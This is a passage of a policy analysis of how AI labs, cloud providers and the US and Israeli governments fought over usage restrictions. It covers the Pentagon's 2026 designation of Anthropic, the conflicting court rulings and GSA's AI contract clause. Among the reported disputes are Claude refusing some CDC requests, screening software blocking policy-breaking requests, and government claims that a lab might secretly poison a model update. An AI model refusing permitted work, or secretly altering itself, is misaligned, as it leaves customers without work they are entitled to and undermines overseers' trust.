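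OpenAI probably had to offer Microsoft some form of exclusivity in the early years to get that support. In 2019, OpenAI was a research lab with little revenue, and a cloud company might not have paid for its training without the prospect of something its competitors lacked. By 2026, however, Amazon was willing to invest $50 billion without exclusive rights to OpenAI's main models. Anthropic raised money from both Amazon and Google and still became the seller of Claude on Bedrock, but that was after ChatGPT had shown how valuable such models could be. It is much less clear that OpenAI also had to let Microsoft leave OpenAI's usage policy out of customers' contracts. Microsoft would have lost some military sales by including the policy, but it would have kept its advantage over Amazon.

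Exclusivity gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI by limiting OpenAI's other ways of reaching customers, while the licence let Microsoft set its own rules for its own customers. The April 2026 amendment ended the exclusivity but kept the licence through 2032. If OpenAI now adopted a stricter rule on military use, it could write the rule into its own contracts, but an agency that disliked it might still be able to buy the same model from Microsoft.

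Direct contracts also make it harder for a lab to keep strict rules, because the customer can press the lab itself to relax them. When Microsoft sold to the Pentagon, officials who were content with Microsoft's terms had no reason to argue with OpenAI over its policy. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that by early 2026, OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon's unclassified systems under an agreement that lifted its ordinary safeguards, and that officials wanted permission for "all lawful use" in classified work too.

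## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the clouds' response

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, like OpenAI, to let it use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic gave way on most points but would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal order he signed a few days later was far narrower, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept selling Claude for non-defence work.

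### How Claude reached classified networks

A lab needs secure, government-cleared computers to provide its models for secret work, and Anthropic got access to them through partners. In November 2024, it announced an arrangement with AWS and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. Palantir built Claude into software it ran on AWS computers cleared for secret material, so analysts could use the model inside a system the government had already approved. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms.

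Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon got and used Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The cloud companies and the Pentagon tested it before approving it for use. From then on, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which went through the same tests.

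The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to a usage policy for Pentagon work, so Anthropic's rules still applied when the military used Claude through them. OpenAI's rules had not applied to the military's use of its model on Azure. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. Anthropic relied on a promise of compliance, because it had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

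For a long time the Pentagon did not regard these restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Why Anthropic refused two uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

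Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. A model used this way could, by itself, identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launch the strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said he was judging from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations.

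On surveillance, Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law was too weak a safeguard because AI makes new kinds possible that "existing law was not written to address". He added that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

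### Why the Pentagon wanted all lawful uses

Hegseth mainly argued that military decisions belong to the president and his commanders. In his view, the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is claiming a veto over those decisions. On 9 January 2026, he ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them.

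The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. By that account, the Pentagon was defending its right to decide and had no plan for either use.

The Pentagon also had two practical complaints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to a military software supplier. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

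The Pentagon's best point is that no commander would want to phone a software company in the middle of a battle. But this objection applies more to the proposed exceptions than to two fixed prohibitions that everyone knows in advance. Even with fixed prohibitions, people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. Anthropic's point about reliability is strong for now and will weaken if models improve. Its point about surveillance is a complaint about gaps in the law. Congress could fill those gaps, but until it does, a company has an understandable reason not to help anyone exploit them.

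Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The case was unusual because Anthropic stood to lose much more than the Pentagon's business by refusing.

### From ultimatum to formal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from specified federal work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other as indispensable to it.

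Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

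The paperwork came afterwards, starting with a four-page risk assessment that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notice on Wednesday. The designation barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. On Thursday, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and extended the prohibition to defence contractors' work for the department. Contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

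Meanwhile, Michael was still trying to reach a deal. On Wednesday morning, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the broad ban would have reached

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, which in 2022 chose them and Oracle to share contracts worth up to $9 billion. All three also sold Claude and provided computing power for it. Amazon and Google owned part of Anthropic, and Microsoft had agreed to invest. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have applied to hosting, selling and investing, and made each of the three choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

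The broad ban would have threatened Anthropic's direct sales as well as its marketplace listings, because both depend on rented computers. Anthropic would have had to find, at short notice and without its largest investors, hosts that did no business with the military. Many of its direct customers also sell to the military, and they would have faced the same choice as the clouds.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that it expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if it could do no business with federal agencies and defence contractors. Most of the threatened loss would therefore have come from other organisations that stopped dealing with Anthropic. In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon had limited power over Anthropic because the lab could do without its contract, and Hegseth tried to increase that power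 by reaching the companies the lab depended on.

The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and at a hearing in July its lawyer called the ban "no longer in case", according to Lawfare, a legal publication. But the government never withdrew it and declined to accept a court order against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly giving no more work to companies that ignored it. Cloud companies therefore still faced a risk, even if their lawyers thought the ban was illegal.

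### What the three clouds said

The cloud providers responded publicly on 5 and 6 March, after the formal designation arrived. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to all its customers except the Pentagon. Google said it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence and that Claude would stay on Google Cloud. Amazon said AWS customers could keep using Claude for any work not connected with the Pentagon.

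Amazon said it was helping customers move their Pentagon-related work to other models on AWS. The order left Amazon little choice about ending Claude's use for that work, and customers with military systems to run needed a replacement. When an agency or contractor replaces Claude with another model on Bedrock, Anthropic loses the customer but Amazon keeps it. The shared log-ins, bills and security approvals that help a lab find customers on a marketplace also help those customers leave. The Pentagon could therefore drop Anthropic more easily than if Anthropic had built and run the secure systems itself.

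On 10 March, Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a court order to halt the government's action.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011, for the Pentagon | 2018, for federal agencies generally |
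| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Vacated, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

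The early rulings had already split. On 26 March, Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post while the case before her continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could therefore sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

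### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin held in August that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking and hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government offered no evidence that it could and later dropped the claim. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it, that many other suppliers could also try to slip something into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and disagreed publicly.

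She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a statement that none were available. The Pentagon's regulations required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had assessed that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She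 also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before losing its right to compete for federal work, because the government had not shown that there was an emergency.

The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin repeatedly acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said it had gone far beyond that.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought the Pentagon must be able to demand more of a supplier it relies on. That is a good reason to end a contract with Anthropic, but a much weaker one for calling the company a potential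 saboteur or keeping it out of agencies that have nothing to do with war.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk under Section 4713. They relied on the facts that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and that the disagreement about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

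The decision depended on the meaning of two verbs in the statute. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must have ill intent to count as a risk. The majority read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow something. On this reading, a supplier that builds limits into its product can count as a risk however good its motives are. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

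Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They thought prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion gave Anthropic a fair process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She concluded from the statute's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

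The majority had a textual point, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and a refusal in the middle of an operation could be dangerous whatever the reason. But Henderson's reading fits the neighbouring words better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and by the majority's definition every software company manipulates its product when it decides what the product will do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

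The evidence about refusals was also thinner than the majority's summary suggests. Lin examined one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Removing a clause from a contract would not change what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. The government also told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusing that term created it.

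Both courts could be right about their own statutes, since the definitions differ. Their constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile, because the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was pending on 20 November, and no decision appears to have been published by early December. Until the court changes its ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors'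 work on them. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### What happened to sales and to the two restrictions

Anthropic lost some business even where the formal designation did not apply. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about dealing with it. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, stopped using Claude within days of Trump's post.

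The company as a whole kept growing. The government cited April and June news reports of its rising revenue as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had been in force since 26 March. The growth shows that Anthropic could prosper without Pentagon business while the broad ban was blocked, but not how it would have fared under four months of that ban.

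Some officials continued to work with Anthropic. In April, the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was supplying for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House staff. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. If those reports are right, part of the department was adopting the model while the department's lawyers were defending Anthropic's exclusion.

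Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the Pentagon's direct threat and the loss of its business. During the autumn negotiations, before Hegseth threatened its partners, Anthropic had been willing to drop most of its other restrictions on military use. That concession shows pressure on its policy from the Pentagon as a buyer, not from a cloud company. No public evidence suggests that Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, though they would have had good reason to ask privately.

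### Did the clouds protect Anthropic?

The clouds arguably acted as a buffer in March 2026. They were large military contractors with a great deal to lose, yet they did not abandon a supplier that the president and the defense secretary had just denounced. Thousands of other businesses could also infer from their statements that three companies with excellent lawyers considered Claude safe to buy, which helped Anthropic a lot in a week when its customers were frightened. PayPal had behaved very differently in 2010, when it read more into a State Department letter about WikiLeaks than the letter contained.

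Selling through several large contractors also gave Anthropic more protection against an order as sweeping as Hegseth's than a small hosting company could have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the military's computing, so the Pentagon could not have punished all three without disrupting its own work.

The less flattering reading is that the clouds backed Anthropic only as far as their lawyers told them they safely could. The timing supports this reading, since Hegseth announced the broad ban on a Friday and the clouds published their positions the following Thursday and Friday, once they had a much milder formal document. Microsoft explicitly based its position on its lawyers' analysis of that document. All three then adopted the designation's limits and stopped supplying Claude for Pentagon work months before any court had ruled on whether the designation was valid.

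This second reading explains more of what happened, but the clouds did resist the excessive caution of other companies, which retreated further than the law required. In March, law firms were suggesting that contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The clouds had a stronger motive than most to resist, since they earned money from Claude, and Amazon and Google owned shares in Anthropic. A smaller lab with no cloud investors could not count on the clouds to read the order so carefully.

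The best evidence of whether the three companies would have protected Anthropic from the government would be their plans between 27 February and 4 March, when the broad ban was the only version anyone had seen. If they had prepared to drop Anthropic, it stayed on their platforms because the designation was worded narrowly, whereas a decision to defy or sue Hegseth would show that they were a real buffer. None of them has published records of those plans. All three complied in the one part of the market where the government had issued a formal order, and Amazon helped customers there move away from Anthropic.

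## Government contracts that limit what a supplier may refuse

The Pentagon was already relying on Claude when it tried to remove Anthropic's last restrictions. A government can avoid that kind of dispute by limiting, before it buys anything, what the supplier may refuse. Israel reportedly got Google and Amazon to accept such limits in 2021. In March 2026, the agency that negotiates contracts for much of the US government proposed its own limits for AI suppliers.

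### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

Project Nimbus is a 2021 agreement for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. In October 2025, *The Guardian* and *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported on its terms from leaked documents. The agreement bans the companies from restricting how government agencies, security services and military units use their clouds, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. The companies cannot suspend or withdraw Israel's access even if it has broken their terms of service. *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, the *+972* article reprinted by Pearls and Irritations, reports that the ban still applies if a company later changes its policies.

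Israeli officials expected employees and shareholders to press the companies to drop Israel. They worried especially that activists would sue the companies under the laws of some European countries, as The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reported.

Under another reported term, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to reveal this, the company must signal it to Israel through a payment. *The Jerusalem Post* put the payment at 100,000 shekels, due within 24 hours, when the company cannot legally identify the foreign country. *The Guardian* cited a legal opinion that this would get around American and European laws against such disclosures.

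Both cloud businesses denied evading any legal obligation. That denial addresses the charge about secret payments but hardly addresses the other term, because a company can promise never to suspend a customer without evading any law. Nobody appears to have published the full contract, and the leaked documents remain the main evidence for both terms.

If the reports are right, Israel took away two powers that AWS keeps over ordinary customers, removal and restriction. It is unclear whether the ban also covers models that AI labs sell on the two clouds. If it does, Amazon might have to refuse a lab's request to cut off an Israeli agency that broke the lab's usage policy.

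### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft supplied the Israeli military under other contracts. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was storing a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

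Microsoft disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for one unit of Israel's defense ministry. Its review had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The decision did not affect the ministry's other business with Microsoft.

Microsoft said it was enforcing its terms of service. Its employees had also been protesting its work for Israel, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had lost their jobs or been arrested. Israeli officials had anticipated such pressure when they negotiated Nimbus.

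The unit appears to have moved the phone calls out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this. If the unit did move the calls there, Amazon had reportedly given up the right to cut off access the way Microsoft did.

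Microsoft's decision therefore probably caused the unit some expense and trouble, but no public evidence shows that it ended the surveillance. The decision does show that a hyperscaler can enforce its rules against a government when the contract leaves it free to. The two cases are weaker evidence of whether Microsoft has stronger principles than Google or Amazon, because those two companies had reportedly promised not to take the same step.

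### The American draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts, called schedules, from which federal agencies order goods and services. On 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received notice that it was a supply chain risk, GSA published a draft clause for AI. GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new schedule contracts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

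GSA would probably have drafted some clause on AI even without the dispute with Anthropic. It based the clause on guidance from the White House budget office, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), and that guidance dates from 2025. But the draft's timing suggests a connection with Anthropic's refusal, and its wording resembles the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered for defence contracts in January.

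GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or a company that supplies it. If the clause conflicted with a supplier's terms, the clause would take precedence.

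The draft also made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning any outside company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the system. A lab could fall under this definition without signing anything with the government or the contractor.

The draft's ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A lab can restrict a model through its usage policy, software that screens requests and answers, or training. The draft would have overridden the usage policy and ruled out screening software wherever the lab had a choice about using it, but it would have largely left trained restrictions in place. A lab that wanted to keep a safeguard would have had a reason to train it into the model, where it is harder to adjust for a customer with a good reason for an exception.

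### One order, step by step

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to rank claims by their risk of fraud. The lab's usage policy forbids ranking people this way unless a person reviews each case, and the lab's screening software blocks requests that seem to break the rule. The agency buys the model from a cloud company that resells it under a GSA contract. Under the March draft, the purchase would have gone roughly like this:

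1. GSA adds the clause to the reseller's contract. The reseller accepts, because it wants to keep selling AI to every agency that orders through GSA.
2. The agency orders the model and starts ranking claims without reviewing each one. The usage policy forbids this, but the clause overrides the policy.
3. The lab's software blocks the requests. The system has now refused because of a discretionary policy, so the reseller is in breach of its contract, although it neither wrote the policy nor runs the software.
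4. The reseller asks the lab to turn the software off for this agency.

The lab could agree, which would loosen its safety policy for one customer. It could refuse, and the reseller would then drop its model from the offer and sell the agency a competitor's. It could also supply a separate version without the screening software, as Anthropic did when it made a version of Claude with looser rules for national security customers. The lab's other customers would keep the safeguard, but the lab would have to maintain two sets of rules and stop the looser version from spreading.

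The draft also allowed the agency and the reseller to agree to change the licence for a particular order, so an agency willing to review each case could have accepted the lab's rule. The lab would not have been a party to that negotiation and would have had to rely on the reseller to argue for the rule.

A reseller's leverage over the lab depends on its size. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a hypothetical company of 200 people that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have to vouch for a lab whose standard online terms it could not negotiate. The lab could ignore a company that small, but it would find it much harder to ignore a hyperscaler that brings in a large share of its revenue. In either case, the government would not need to contact the lab, because the reseller's own liability would give it a reason to demand the change.

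### How GSA changed the clause

Industry objected to the licence, to a ban on foreign AI components, and to the informal way GSA was making the rule. GSA extended the comment period, then published a very different draft on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that the new draft dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. GSA issued a final version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October.

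| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work described in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals based on a supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with a supplier's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Duties of AI suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
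| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that the June licence covered only the model's commercially available features, and only for the purposes in the contract or order. The benefits agency could not rely on that licence to use a fraud tool for an unrelated purpose. The lab could also keep its screening software, and if it read the order beforehand, it could refuse to take part before the agency depended on its model.

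But the lab's usage policy would still be weak. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert, reported that the final clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. If the order itself called for ranking claims without individual review, the agency could plausibly argue that the licence allowed it and that the clause overrode the lab's rule.

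The lab's duties under the final clause may depend on who runs the model. The clause covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but it defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. A lab handles the customer's data when it operates its own service on a cloud marketplace, as Anthropic does in Microsoft Foundry. If AWS runs the lab's model on Bedrock, the lab may not handle that data, and the duties might then apply only to AWS. The lab would have less paperwork but would also be further from any discussion of how the agency uses its model.

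This narrower rule addressed an industry complaint. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose products anyone can download without telling them. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

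### Pressure on the model itself

The clause's neutrality rules could have a wider effect than the licence because they concern how a lab builds its model. The March draft required contractors to keep AI systems from favouring "ideological dogmas" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. This requirement implemented a July 2025 executive order that restricted agencies to models meeting "unbiased AI principles". The June draft dropped the example but made the duty stricter.

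The final clause mostly dropped this language. It calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. The government can still run its own tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that nobody knows what ideological content means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to try to coerce a vendor, though with less room than before.

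Labs already have good reason to want accurate models, so the final wording may change little. But if an agency used the tests to demand different answers on a political subject, the effect could spread to everyone. A lab can loosen its usage policy for one customer without affecting the rest, but training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so the lab might prefer to change the model it sells to all of them.

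Part of the clause favours stronger safeguards. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA also capped what a contractor can owe for removing a model after the government ends an order for cause. The cap is 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. This gives resellers less reason to drop a lab whose model might fail a test.

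Anthropic kept selling to civilian agencies. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded a government-wide agreement that gives agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Eight months earlier, President Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA evidently did not see Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as a reason to keep Claude out of the rest of the government.

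### The Pentagon's other suppliers

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. SpaceX now includes xAI, the maker of Grok. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists Oracle as the eighth company. DW reported that Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute over safety restrictions.

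The Pentagon said it would use the technology to combine data, help commanders understand a situation and support their decisions. It described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters report in Hiru News.

These phrases do not rule out all limits, since a contract can permit every lawful use and still require human approval for some of them, or let the supplier keep its own screening software. Two months after the announcement, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Companies may have negotiated limits that the announcement did not mention, but the public cannot check them.

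It is also unclear whether the cloud companies' promises cover other companies' models. Amazon and Microsoft sell these as well as their own. If Amazon agreed to supply everything on its marketplace for any lawful use, a lab that sells there would be in much the same position as the lab in the fraud example. If Amazon promised only its own technology, each lab could still set its own terms.

### Should the law be the only limit?

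The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, legislators can forbid a use, and judges can stop an agency that breaks the law, but nobody elected the executives of a cloud company or an AI lab. If each supplier sets its own prohibitions, what an agency may do for the public depends on which company won the contract, whereas a law against a harmful use would bind every agency and supplier.

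Governments also need their services to keep working. An agency that has spent years moving its records to one cloud cannot leave in a week, so a supplier that changes its policy after a newspaper story could interrupt payments to people uninvolved in the story. Israel's reported terms make sense as protection against such interruptions, even though they also protect conduct that breaks the supplier's rules.

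Suppliers reply that selling to the government is voluntary. Smith told Microsoft's staff that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". A company that declines a job does not veto a public decision if another company will do the work, and the Pentagon signed up eight others without Anthropic. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the announcement presented the use of several suppliers as a way to avoid depending on one.

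This reply is weaker when only one company makes what the government needs. It also assumes that a company can refuse one job without losing much other business. Under the March draft, a lab that insisted on its rules could have lost every agency customer that bought through GSA's resellers, though most of those agencies would never have asked for the forbidden use. That would make it much harder for a lab to refuse, and no agency would have to show that it wanted the use.

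Suppliers can also argue, as Amodei did about surveillance, that law lags behind what the technology can do. Software that transcribes and searches phone calls makes a huge archive of them far more powerful than it was when people had to listen to each one, even if the law on collecting them stays the same. But this argument shows only that someone should impose a limit until legislators catch up, not that a company should choose it. A company might choose the limit to please investors or avoid bad publicity.

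The Israeli case exposes a gap in the argument from elections, because the people whose calls Unit 8200 intercepted were mostly Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who cannot vote for the Israeli government. Secrecy causes a similar problem for voters, who, like most legislators, cannot object to a use they have never heard of. A supplier's rules are only a partial remedy, because the supplier often cannot see what happens on a classified network either.

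The government's case is therefore strongest against a supplier that cuts off a service its customer already depends on, and much weaker against one that states its limits before anyone signs. A contract can protect the customer with long notice periods, fixed rules and help in moving to another supplier, without giving the customer a right to use the service for any lawful purpose. GSA's June licence came fairly close to this. It tied the permitted use to the work in each order, so a lab could read what the agency wanted and decline at the start.

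## Amazon's warning and the order that withdrew Fable 5

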